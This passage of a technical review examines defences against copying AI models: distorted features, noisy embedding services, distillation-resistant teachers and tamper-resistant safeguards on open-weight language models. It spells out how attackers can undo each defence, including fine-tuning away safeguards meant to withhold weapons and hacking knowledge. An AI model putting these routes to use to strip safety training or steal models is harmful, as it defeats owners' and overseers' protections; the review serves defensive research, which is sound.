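Here *u*<sub>j</sub> says where in the picture a pattern appears, *v*<sub>j</sub> says which features it involves, and the singular value σ<sub>j</sub> is its strength. ASVP multiplies the *k* largest singular values by a factor *h*:

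$$X' = h\sum_{j \le k} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top} + \sum_{j > k} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

With *k* = 1 and *h* = 5, singular values of 10, 4 and 1 become 50, 4 and 1. The mildest settings that Hu and colleagues count as effective are much more drastic, multiplying 40 to 60 percent of the singular values by 100.

The table gives two measures of picture quality for super-resolution, the task of enlarging a picture and restoring its detail. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the error per pixel in decibels, where higher is better and a loss of 3 dB means about twice the squared error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure with the true picture, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The teacher is a ResNet-18. ResNet-9 is a small student, and SwinIR is a transformer that draws on a wider area of the picture.

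| Defence | Teacher | ResNet-9 student | SwinIR student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.07 dB, 0.831 | 31.16 dB, 0.764 | 31.98 dB, 0.838 |
| Weak noise | 29.89 dB, 0.641 | 28.73 dB, 0.342 | 28.77 dB, 0.503 |
| Strong noise | 28.48 dB, 0.382 | 28.03 dB, 0.291 | 28.06 dB, 0.398 |
| ASVP | 32.07 dB, 0.831 | 28.01 dB, 0.106 | 31.05 dB, 0.706 |

ASVP severely degraded the ResNet-9 student without harming the teacher, while noise harmed both. The SwinIR student lost less than 1 dB with this teacher, but fell from 32.37 to 29.02 dB when the teacher was also a SwinIR model.

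The comparison with noise is unfair, however, because the noise clearly entered the features that the teacher itself used, whereas ASVP distorts a separate copy. Noise added only to a copy would have preserved the teacher's quality just as well, so the singular values have nothing to do with that result. If customers want only the finished picture, it is simpler for the provider to send no features.

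### Undoing the amplification

ASVP cannot protect open-source restoration models, though Hu and colleagues present it as a practical way to do so. It doesn't change the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can get the original features by deleting the ASVP module or reading the features before the module copies them. Only hardware that hides the computation of the original features from the user could prevent this.

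Even an attacker who sees only the altered copy can reverse the change. With *k* = 1 and *h* = 5, dividing the first singular value by 5 turns 50, 4 and 1 back into 10, 4 and 1. The patterns *u*<sub>j</sub> and *v*<sub>j</sub> did not change, so this restores the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors.

An attacker who does not know *k* and *h* can look for a large gap between consecutive values. Multiplying the first value by 100 gives 1,000, 4 and 1, and the gap between the first two shows where the amplification stopped. The size of the gap roughly indicates *h*, and the attacker can try several values of *h* and keep the one that produces the best student.

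There is also a way to do without either number. If the attacker sets every singular value to 1, the original and the altered matrix become identical:

$$\sum_j u_j v_j^{\top}$$

A student trained to match this matrix learns the same thing whether or not the teacher is defended. The attacker loses the strengths of the patterns, but these are only 64 numbers, while the matrix has 262,144 entries. This step would exaggerate the weakest patterns, which may be mostly noise, so the attacker might do better to drop them.

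One of Hu and colleagues' results suggests that the students failed because they could not learn from targets hundreds of times larger than usual. In some tests on removing haze, the defence amplified all of the singular values, which makes *X*′ equal to *h* times *X* and so changes only the scale of the features. The student's SSIM still fell below 0.5 at the larger values of *h*, compared with 0.820 without the defence. Many feature-matching methods rescale features to a standard size before comparing them, which would cancel this version of the defence.

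Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries any of this. Their closest experiment let the student choose which altered features to learn from. The student reached 29.12 dB with features from the early layers and 27.91 dB with late ones, compared with 31.98 dB from a clean teacher. They add that learning from all stages at once harms the student most. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the SwinIR student, whose clean score was also 31.98 dB, reached 31.05 dB under the full defence.

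The paper's account of the training is also inconsistent. It first describes students that match the teacher's hidden features, but later describes all students in the experiments as learning from the teacher's outputs. ASVP leaves those outputs unchanged, so it could not have harmed a student that learned only from them. The affected students must have matched features, but it is unclear how much weight feature matching had in their training.

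An attacker can ignore the features and train on the restored pictures, which ASVP deliberately keeps clean. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies only to students that rely on the teacher's internal features.

Distilling the undefended teachers also gave students little benefit in these experiments. The ResNet-9 student reached 31.63 dB when trained without a teacher, but only 31.16 dB with the undefended ResNet-18. Hu and colleagues paired four teachers with four students for super-resolution, and undefended distillation improved the PSNR in only three of the 16 pairs, by at most 0.34 dB. In the other 13, an attacker with the training pictures would do at least as well by training the student without the teacher. An attacker without sharp originals would need the teacher more, but could train on its restored pictures instead.

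### When the features are the product

An embedding service cannot withhold its features, so it has to send numbers that are useful to honest customers but not to someone training a copy. The simplest alterations are adding random noise, rounding each number, and keeping only the largest numbers in each embedding while setting the rest to zero.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, tested adding noise, keeping only the largest numbers and rounding against their own attack on image encoders. The attacker sends several crops of each picture to the service and averages the embeddings. The attacker then trains a copy to match each picture's average and to keep the embeddings of different pictures apart. Adding noise reduced the service's performance more than the copy's. Keeping only the largest numbers weakened the attack but severely damaged the service, and rounding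 had little effect on either.

An attacker can probably reduce the noise by embedding the same picture several times and averaging the results. If the noise in each embedding is independent, the average of ten embeddings has only about a third as much noise as a single one. An honest customer who embeds each picture once gets the full amount of noise.

The attack also takes little data and computing time. Wu and colleagues copied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, using 60,000 pictures and about 16 hours on a workstation graphics card. Copies of this encoder and of one that Google trained on ImageNet reached 81 to 99 percent of the originals' accuracy, depending on the task.

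An attacker can also learn to remove the alteration. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained 128 encoders and applied common defences to them, which produced pairs of clean and altered embeddings. They used these pairs to train one network to recognise which defence a service uses and another to restore the clean embedding, then added both networks to existing attacks. On CIFAR-10, copies made with the StolenEncoder attack had the following accuracy, in percent.

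| Defence | Attack alone | Attack with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Largest numbers only | 63.55 | 76.12 |
| Rounding | 64.57 | 77.23 |
| Noise | 62.33 | 78.59 |

The recovery step also helped against a defence the attacker had never seen. When trained only on rounding and largest-number defences, it raised the copy's accuracy against the noise defence from 60.66 to 71.24 percent. These three defences treat every customer alike, so an attacker can reproduce them and train against them.

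### Noise that grows with the customer's range

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposes estimating how much of the space of possible embeddings each account has seen, and adding more noise to the embeddings it receives as that share grows. This affects copying more than ordinary use, because copying the encoder requires embeddings from all over the space, while a task such as sorting photographs of clothing needs only a small region of it.

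To estimate the share, the service sorts every embedding it returns into one of 4,096 buckets, using a hash function that usually puts similar embeddings in the same bucket. It then counts the buckets the account has filled. In tests on an encoder trained on ImageNet, 50,000 queries from an ordinary task such as recognising house numbers filled less than 30 percent of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet pictures filled 80 percent.

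If *c* is the share of buckets filled, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma(c) = \lambda\left(e^{\frac{c}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}} - 1\right)$$

The owner chooses a share β at which the noise should reach the level α, and a small number λ that keeps the noise low before that. Dubiński and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.8 and λ to one millionth, which gives these values:

| Buckets filled | Standard deviation of the noise |
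|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.0002 |
| 50 percent | 0.006 |
| 70 percent | 0.18 |
| 80 percent | 1.0 |

Classifiers built on the embeddings do no better than guessing once the noise reaches about 0.5, which happens at 76 percent.

An attacker could try to get around this by spreading queries over several accounts, so B4B also scrambles the embeddings differently for each account, for instance by shuffling the numbers or applying a random affine map (multiplying the embedding by a matrix and adding a constant). A customer with one account can train a classifier on scrambled embeddings almost as well as on plain ones. An attacker with two accounts gets two incompatible sets of embeddings. To combine them, the attacker has to send some of the same pictures through both accounts and learn a map from one set to the other.

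The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The honest customer trains a classifier on the service's embeddings, while the attackers train theirs on embeddings from their copies. All attackers queried the service with ImageNet pictures.

| Who queried | No defence | B4B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 90.41 | 90.24 |
| Attacker, one account, 50,000 queries | 65.2 | 35.72 |
| Attacker, one account, 100,000 queries | 68.1 | 12.01 |
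| Attacker, two accounts, 50,000 queries each | – | 39.56 |
| Attacker, six accounts, about 16,700 queries each | – | 26.62 |

This is a strong result for a single account, because extra queries made the copy worse and the honest customer lost almost nothing. An attacker who watched the copy's accuracy would stop querying early, so 35.72 percent is a fairer measure of the protection than 12.01 percent. The second account raised that figure by about four points.

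### How far several accounts could get

Dubiński and colleagues limited their experiments with several accounts to about 100,000 queries in total. They used the first 10,000 queries from each account to learn the map between two accounts, and they point out that with ten accounts, this budget would leave no queries for training the copy. A determined attacker can afford 10,000 shared queries per account, given the low prices that Tamber and colleagues paid and the thousands of accounts in the campaigns against Claude.

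Far fewer shared pictures may be enough. The encoder's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so an affine map between two accounts has 2,048 × 2,049 unknowns. Each shared picture supplies 2,048 equations, so without noise, 2,049 sufficiently varied pictures determine the map exactly. Noise makes the map less accurate, but at the settings above there is hardly any noise until an account has filled half the buckets. An attacker could sort the pictures by subject and give each account a narrow range, so that every account looks like an honest customer.

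Dubiński and colleagues considered such strategies. If one account has to share pictures with all the others, it covers much of the space and so triggers the noise. The attacker could instead link the accounts in a chain, where each shares pictures only with the next. They call this the least conspicuous strategy but reject it because the number of maps would grow super-exponentially. That seems mistaken, since a chain of *n* accounts needs only *n* − 1 maps if the attacker applies them one after another. Errors would build up along the chain, and only an experiment could show how quickly.

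The service can scramble each embedding by converting it into a list of zeros and ones. This resisted the mapping best, even with 10,000 shared pictures, but it lowered the honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.41 to 88.78 percent.

Attackers may eventually be able to do without shared queries. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates text embeddings from one model's space to another's without any text embedded by both. It relies on different models arranging meanings in similar ways. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. Jha and colleagues did not test vec2vec on deliberately scrambled embeddings, and a strong affine map distorts the distances it uses. It also trained on a million embeddings from each model and needed several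 attempts to find a good run, so it is not yet a practical way to combine data from small accounts.

### Honest customers with wide interests

B4B depends on honest customers having narrow tasks. The customers in its tests wanted to recognise ten kinds of clothing or ten digits. Many customers of a text embedding service want to search a large and varied collection of documents, and their queries may cover as much of the embedding space as a thief's. Tamber and colleagues trained their copies on passages from web pages, which a company building a search engine would also send. A provider would have to either give such customers noisy embeddings or exempt them, and a thief could pose as an exempt customer. Dubiński and colleagues warn that stricter settings might harm more complicated tasks, and that the settings are hard to choose automatically.

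An attacker who wants to copy only part of an encoder's ability, such as its skill with medical scans, can keep their queries within one region of the embedding space and receive almost unaltered embeddings.

Later work applies the idea to graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks such as social ties or bank transfers. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) divides the training graph into communities of closely connected members and counts how many communities each account's queries have reached. As the count rises, the service distorts its answers more, whether they are labels, probabilities or embeddings. Xu and colleagues report that the defence held against three kinds of adaptive attacker. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) argues that ADAGE needs a history of queries before it can act, which leaves the model exposed early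 in an attack. B4B has the same weakness, which an attacker with many new accounts can exploit repeatedly.

The assumption that one account belongs to one kind of user is also doubtful. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that older detectors are designed for accounts that are either entirely honest or entirely hostile, but attackers can mix their queries with ordinary traffic or spread them over many users. Spreading the queries could defeat B4B, but mixing alone would not, because extra harmless queries never empty a bucket.

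A provider can also return only similarity scores instead of embeddings, as *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) suggests. This would suit customers who only want to rank documents. But an attacker with precise scores against enough fixed texts can recover an embedding up to a linear map, just as they can recover the last hidden features from complete logits. To prevent this, the provider would have to round the scores heavily or return only the ranking.

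As a different precaution, Tamber and colleagues recommend building the encoder on a base model that attackers cannot guess. Judging by its public tokenizer, the tool that cuts text into tokens, Cohere's encoder appears to have started from BERT, an open language model from Google. The students also started from BERT, and copying Cohere's model took less data than copying OpenAI's. The student of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on a web search test with 100,000 examples, while the student of OpenAI's model scored 64.9 with 400,000. Hiding the base model thus raises the price of a copy, but that price is very low to begin with. Providers can also watermark the embeddings, which may identify a copy but does not prevent one.

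### Models split between a device and a server

Split inference divides a model between a customer's device and a server. The device usually runs the early layers and sends their features to the server, which runs the rest. Every time someone uses the model, therefore, features leave the machine that computed them.

Most research on this arrangement tries to protect the customer's data from the server. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes attacks that reconstruct the customer's picture from the features, and defences such as NoPeek, which trains the early layers to reveal little about the picture. The features must still contain what the server needs to produce its answer, and a student could learn from that. Copying the model has received much less attention. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025), which covers models that a device and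 a server train together in this way, sorts the attacks into reconstructing data, inferring labels, inferring other properties of the data and manipulating the model, but has no separate class for theft.

Theft is still possible. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes UnSplit, an attack in which the server alternates between guessing the device's layers and guessing the private input until both fit the features it received. The server ends up with an approximate copy of those layers as well as the data.

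Protecting the customer's privacy also conflicts with protecting the owner's model. According to the survey, features from deeper layers retain less detail of the picture, although depth alone does not guarantee privacy. But moving the split deeper puts more of the owner's layers on a device that an attacker may control.

Altering the features in transit would not help the owner against an attacker who controls the device. If the device distorts the features before sending them, the attacker can read them first. If the server runs the early layers and sends distorted features to the device, the layers on the device must be able to use them, so the attacker already has what is needed to interpret them.

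## Training weights that resist distillation and retraining

Distorting the features a server sends out does not stop an attacker who has the weights. The owner can still look for weights that give correct answers but make the model hard to distill into a student or slow to retrain for a new task. This protection would run through the whole network, so an attacker could not remove it by replacing one part, whereas a Nasty Teacher's false peaks may sit mostly in the final layer.

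### Rewarding a teacher for being unlike a student

The most direct attempt at resistance to distillation comes from Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. They take a finished language model and train it further by reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R_{\mathrm{task}}(s)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_C)$$

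Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>T</sub> is a frozen copy of the original, and π<sub>C</sub> is a small proxy model for the attacker's student. The first term rewards correct answers *s*, and the second penalises the model for drifting from the original. The third makes the model more like the proxy when η is negative, which should make it easier to learn from, and less like the proxy when η is positive, which should make it harder to learn from. Zhan and colleagues set η to −1 for "distillable" teachers and to 1 for "undistillable" ones.

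In practice, the third term becomes a reward for each answer:

$$R_{\mathrm{calib}}(s) = \log \pi_\theta(s) - \log \pi_C(s)$$

Suppose the model writes two correct solutions to a problem. It gives the first a log-probability of −40 and the small proxy model gives it −90, so the reward is 50. The second gets −42 and −60, so its reward is 18. Both solutions earn the same task reward, so with a positive η training favours the first, which the proxy would hardly ever write. Log-probabilities add up across tokens, so a long answer with many unusual choices can earn more reward than a short, plain one.

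The reward uses only each model's score for the whole text, so the two models can have different tokenizers, and the owner can use a proxy from another model family.

### How much the students lost

Zhan and colleagues treated Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, using a proxy with 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B using a proxy with 0.6 billion. The students were larger than the proxies, at 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters respectively. They learned by on-policy distillation, which an attacker with the weights can run without limit. In this method, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each token of that answer, and the student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's.

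The table shows accuracy in percent on BigMath level 4, a set of mathematics problems, and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| | Gemma, BigMath 4 | Gemma, MMLU-Pro | Qwen, BigMath 4 | Qwen, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher before treatment | 63.9 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Teacher after treatment | 64.9 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| Student before distillation | 41.3 | 34.4 | 52.6 | 29.7 |
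| Student of the original teacher | 49.5 | 39.2 | 50.2 | 45.7 |
| Student of the treated teacher | 16.5 | 27.5 | 21.5 | 12.3 |

As with the Nasty Teacher, the collapse overstates the protection, because the attacker can go back to the student from before distillation. On BigMath, the Gemma attacker then misses the 8.2 points that the original teacher would have added. The Qwen attacker loses nothing, since ordinary distillation made that student slightly worse. The strongest of the four results is Qwen on MMLU-Pro, where the treatment prevents a gain of 16 points.

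The treated teachers scored higher than the originals, but this does not show that the defence leaves accuracy intact. Reinforcement learning on a task usually improves a model at that task, and Zhan and colleagues report no teacher trained on the task reward alone for comparison. The distillable versions reached 65.6 and 66.3 percent on BigMath, so the loss of accuracy on tasks covered by the treatment looks small. The loss can be large on other tasks. After treatment on mathematics only, Qwen3-8B fell from 65.5 to 48.2 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 32.1 to 19.5 percent on superGPQA, a harder test of knowledge. Gemma held its score on MMLU-Pro and lost 2.6 points on superGPQA. An owner would have to treat the model on everything its customers use it for, or accept losses of this kind.

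The appendix adds two more teacher-student pairs. In one, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student fell from 67.2 to 6.4 percent on school mathematics, while its 8-billion-parameter teacher lost half a point. In the other, a Qwen3-4B student fell from 88.9 to 11.8 percent, but the untreated teacher scored only 79.9, so there was little reason to distil it for mathematics.

### How the misled students fail

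Zhan and colleagues examined questions that the students had answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards, and described three kinds of failure. On questions of fact, students often gave fluent, confident and false answers. In reasoning, they reached a correct intermediate result, began to check it again and switched to a wrong one. When the treated teachers continued from the same half-finished text, they kept the correct answer 89 to 95 percent of the time, so they could recover where their students could not. Some students also repeated a phrase until they ran out of space, or drifted away from the required answer format.

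Part of the explanation may be that distillation from the treated teachers more often rewards incorrect solutions. For each question, Zhan and colleagues checked which of two solutions written by the student, one correct and one incorrect, had the lower distillation loss. With the original Gemma teacher, the incorrect solution had the lower loss on 22.8 percent of the BigMath questions, compared with 38.5 percent for the treated one. For Qwen, the share rose from 36.3 to 46.3 percent. The student's average divergence from the teacher explains the results less well. For Qwen, it stayed at 0.21 per token on BigMath even though the student collapsed. For Gemma, it rose with both treated versions, including the one meant to be easier to learn from. Zhan and colleagues conclude that their method works by widening or narrowing the gap between student and teacher, but their measurements only partly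 support that.

The sample outputs contain odd passages. On a school problem about selling eggs, the treated Qwen3-8B finds the answer and then discusses adding numbers that "don't affect the final answer but confuse the model". The treated Gemma brings up the Swahili word for eggs and the Fibonacci sequence. The training objective doesn't require deliberate confusion, so these plans may come from a prompt used during training. Such passages are easy to spot, so an attacker could have another model delete them, much as Libon and colleagues recovered accuracy by deleting the repetitive passages that antidistillation sampling produces.

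### Attacks on the treated teacher that remain untested

Zhan and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. All their misled students were trained by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student wrote. An attacker can instead collect the teacher's own solutions, discard those with a wrong final answer and train on the rest. The treated teacher must still produce solutions with correct final answers, because the treatment rewards them. With the original Gemma teacher, training on the teacher's text brought the student to 48.2 percent on BigMath, compared with 49.5 percent for on-policy distillation. This method was also much faster for the Qwen pair, taking about 50 hours to generate the text and 12 hours to train on an H100 graphics card, compared with 197 hours for on-policy distillation.

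An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the teacher before distilling it, by running the paper's procedure with a negative η and their own student as the proxy. When this was done to the original Qwen teacher, the student scored 61.5 percent on BigMath, 11 points more than with ordinary distillation. Nobody has reported trying it on a treated teacher. The attacker would have no copy of the original for the penalty term, but could use the treated model instead, since its answers are still good. The owner's treatment took 141.5 GPU-hours. If reversing it took as long, on-policy distillation would need about 1.7 times as much compute, which would deter few attackers.

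The third gap is feature matching. The treatment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additions to the original weight matrices without changing the matrices themselves, and the penalty term kept the outputs near the original's. Much of the original computation therefore probably survives in the hidden layers, where a student could learn from it, though how much survives is an open question. An attacker does not need feature matching for the models in these experiments, because the untreated originals are public, as they were for DOGe.

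### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Reinforcement learning might also repair a misled student. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious attacker would use it anyway. They trained each of eight small base models on the same mathematics questions, once by distillation and once by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning gave the more accurate model in seven cases. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone in all five cases they had enough computing power to try. Their explanation is that distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably.

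They tested this on antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent in relative terms. The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives the student's average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of math problems.

| Distillation data | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 |
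| Weak defence | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Medium defence | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Strong defence | 13.1 | 34.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, the medium defence lowered the student's score by more than seven points, and afterwards it didn't lower it at all. But by then the defence had little left to protect, because the undefended teacher's student finished only 0.3 points above one that never had a teacher. Minerva, one of the harder problem sets, gives clearer evidence. There the student reached 36.9 percent with no teacher, 39.4 with the undefended one, and 39.3 and 39.2 with the weak and medium defences, so the attacker kept nearly the whole gain.

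The defence did better with Llama-3.2-3B as the student. After reinforcement learning, that student averaged 24.3 percent without a teacher and 27.9 percent with an undefended one, but only 22.3 percent with the weak defence and 21.4 percent with the medium one. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect a worse teacher, since the defence had also lowered the teacher's accuracy. Either way, the attacker gained nothing by distilling from the defended teacher.

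The other defence they examined was hiding a model's reasoning and returning a summary. They gave summaries and final answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 to a weak open model and had it write plausible full reasoning. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they could also obtain the hidden reasoning for comparison. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on the reconstructions did about as well on hard problems as those trained on the hidden reasoning. Reasoning that the weak model wrote without the summaries gave no benefit, so the useful information came from the summaries.

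Neither experiment involved a teacher whose weights had been changed to resist distillation, and the results give mixed evidence about such a teacher. Rewards for correct answers might quickly train a student out of endless checking and repetition. But the misled students had also become less able to find a correct answer even with repeated attempts, so reinforcement learning would have fewer correct attempts to build on. The share of BigMath level 4 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.4 to 33.9 percent for the Gemma student and from 69.0 to 38.0 percent for the Qwen student. The strong setting in the table did similar damage, and that student never caught up with the one that had no teacher.

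### When a confident teacher harms a limited student

A good teacher can harm a student that lacks some of its abilities, and a theory from the neighbouring field of adversarial distillation explains how. Adversarial distillation trains image classifiers to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to a picture by having them imitate a teacher that already can. More robust teachers sometimes produce less robust students. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this to training images that the student cannot learn robustly.

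They trained 60 models of each architecture in various ways and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for the small MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for a much larger network. Whether an image is learnable therefore depends on the student's architecture.

Their mathematical model has two classes and two useful features. The student can represent one feature but is blind to the other, and every image also contains random noise. Let *f* be the student's score for the correct class and *g* the teacher's, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is then

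$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f} = \sigma(f) - \sigma(g)$$

When an image contains only the feature the student cannot detect, the student's score starts near 0, a probability of one half. If the teacher's probability is also near one half, the gradient is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing from the image. If the teacher's probability is near 1, the gradient is about −0.5, and training pushes the student's probability towards 1 too. The student can only get there by memorising the noise in that particular image. Lee and Chung prove that an attacker can then exploit the memorised patterns to push the student's error on new images to about one half or more. When the teacher's probability is near one half, the error approaches zero.

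Their experiments support this. Across five distillation methods, students averaged 50.6 percent accuracy under attack when the teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images were uncertain, compared with 40.7 percent when they were confident.

The theory does not establish that the treated language models work the same way, by acting confidently where a small student cannot follow, although the detours that only the teacher recovers from fit that explanation. It covers a two-layer network that sorts images into two classes, and the harm it predicts is to robustness. On unaltered images, students of the confident and the unsure teacher scored 84.3 and 85.1 percent, a far smaller difference than the collapse that Zhan and colleagues report. The confident teacher in the theory is also always right, and Lee and Chung show that it has almost exactly the same effect as training on the true labels.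 That could cancel the benefit of having a teacher, but it could not explain a student that ends up far worse than it began. The treated language models must do something more, and their preference for incorrect solutions is one possible explanation.

If the mechanism does carry over, a defence that relies on the student's limits should weaken as the student grows, because the number of unlearnable images fell by more than four fifths between the smallest network and the largest. An attacker with the weights can choose a student nearly as large as the teacher, or make one by pruning the teacher.

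### From non-transferable to non-fine-tunable models

Researchers have worked longer on weights that resist retraining, mostly to stop people from adapting published models for harmful uses. The first methods, called non-transferable learning, trained an image classifier to do well on its intended images and badly on a restricted set. They rewarded wrong answers on the restricted images, or pushed the features of those images away from the features of the intended ones. This makes the released model useless for the restricted task, but only until someone trains it further. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few samples of the restricted task can restore good performance.

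Deng and colleagues therefore set a harder goal, non-fine-tunable learning. Adapting the model to the restricted task should take at least as much work as training a new model from scratch, which is the most any defence can achieve. They report reaching this goal for image classifiers and image generators in tests covering seven restricted tasks, three fine-tuning methods and five optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes).

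The owner has to choose the restricted tasks in advance and have examples of them. This suits a developer who wants to block a short list of abuses, but it is poorly suited to preventing theft, because a thief may want to retrain the model for any profitable task, including the ones it was built for.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

SOPHON and many later defences share a training method with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the owner copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. In the outer loop, the owner measures how well that attack went and adjusts the original weights so that it would have gone worse. The owner then discards the copy, and the process starts again from the adjusted weights. For Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, who brought the method to large language models under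 the name TAR, the outer loop minimises

$$\lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{resist}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is low when the attacked copy still performs badly on the restricted subject. The second loss preserves the model's other abilities, partly by keeping its features on harmless text close to their earlier values.

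To calculate the outer adjustment exactly, the owner would have to trace how a small change in the original weights affects every later step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead writes the attacked weights as θ + Δ, treats Δ as a constant, and applies the gradient found at θ + Δ directly to θ. This is an approximation because Δ would change if the attack started from different weights.

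The choice of the first loss matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues reversed the attacker's loss, so that the owner gained whenever the attacker's predictions got worse, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for making its next-token predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually held the attacker back throughout the rehearsal.

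Each rehearsal lasted 64 steps, and the outer loop ran 750 times. Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, for 500 steps by default. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the restricted knowledge was expert material in three fields that could help someone build weapons or break into computers. The table gives percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing scores 25.

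| Field | Restricted questions, no defence | Restricted questions, TAR after attacks | General questions, no defence | General questions, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Earlier methods for removing knowledge were much less resistant to attack. In biology, attacks restored their average score to between 61 and 66 percent. TAR, however, lowered general knowledge scores by more than ten points on average, a loss few owners of a commercial model would accept. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that the defence was less reliable against attacks unlike those used in its training, including some that train only a small set of added weights and some with unusual learning rates.

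### How long the protection lasts

*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, repeats an observation that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other people put the best defences at several hundred. Its own tests found that current defences mostly fail. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that makes a model's features for harmful text look like noise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that changes as minor as a new random seed, different training software or another learning-rate schedule overturned the original conclusions.

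Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker simply keeps training in the same way. They reviewed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 and 2026, and found that all protect only against a limited kind of attacker. Some keep the model well behaved under small changes to its weights or features. Some remove information from the features present at release. Others train the model against a short simulated attack, and others tie harmful and harmless abilities together, so that learning one damages the other. Nothing maintains these protections after release. Simulating a longer attack doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the finished weights.

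Several newer defences assume that the attacker will succeed in retraining the model, and aim to make the result useless. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and trains the model so that, after such a step, it answers ordinary requests with a fixed error word. SEAM trains the model so that improving on harmful requests makes it worse at everything else. This approach would suit an owner worried about theft, since a thief would gain little from a model that stops working when retrained.

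The tests covered six of the fifteen defences on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacks used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and each run trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful the model's replies are for harmful requests, rose by 0.37 on average. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

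The score rose in all 72 runs, but this is limited evidence against the defences, since the smallest rise was only 0.022 and a defence that made the attack ten times slower would also show a rise. The timing is stronger evidence, because in most runs the defended models became harmful within the first pass through the data, after about the same amount of training as the undefended ones. What Sakamoto and colleagues call the locking factor would be close to one.

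One combination of defense and model did withstand retraining. VAA, which trains a model to stay safe when someone shifts its weights slightly, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 at all three learning rates. But the defended Zephyr scored 42.5 percent on tests of general ability before any attack, against 66.4 percent for the undefended model. CTRAP is meant to make a retrained model collapse, but the loss of general ability was much smaller than intended. On Zephyr, retraining raised harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52, while general ability fell from 57.4 to 50.1 percent.

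The experiments are limited because Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with a single set of training data, and did not test TAR or RepNoise. Restoring answers that a model has learned to refuse is probably also easier than teaching it a new skill, so a defence could work better against a thief who wants to train the model for a new use. Developers have added little evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering, and identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only one known to have undergone adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

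### Combining the two kinds of resistance

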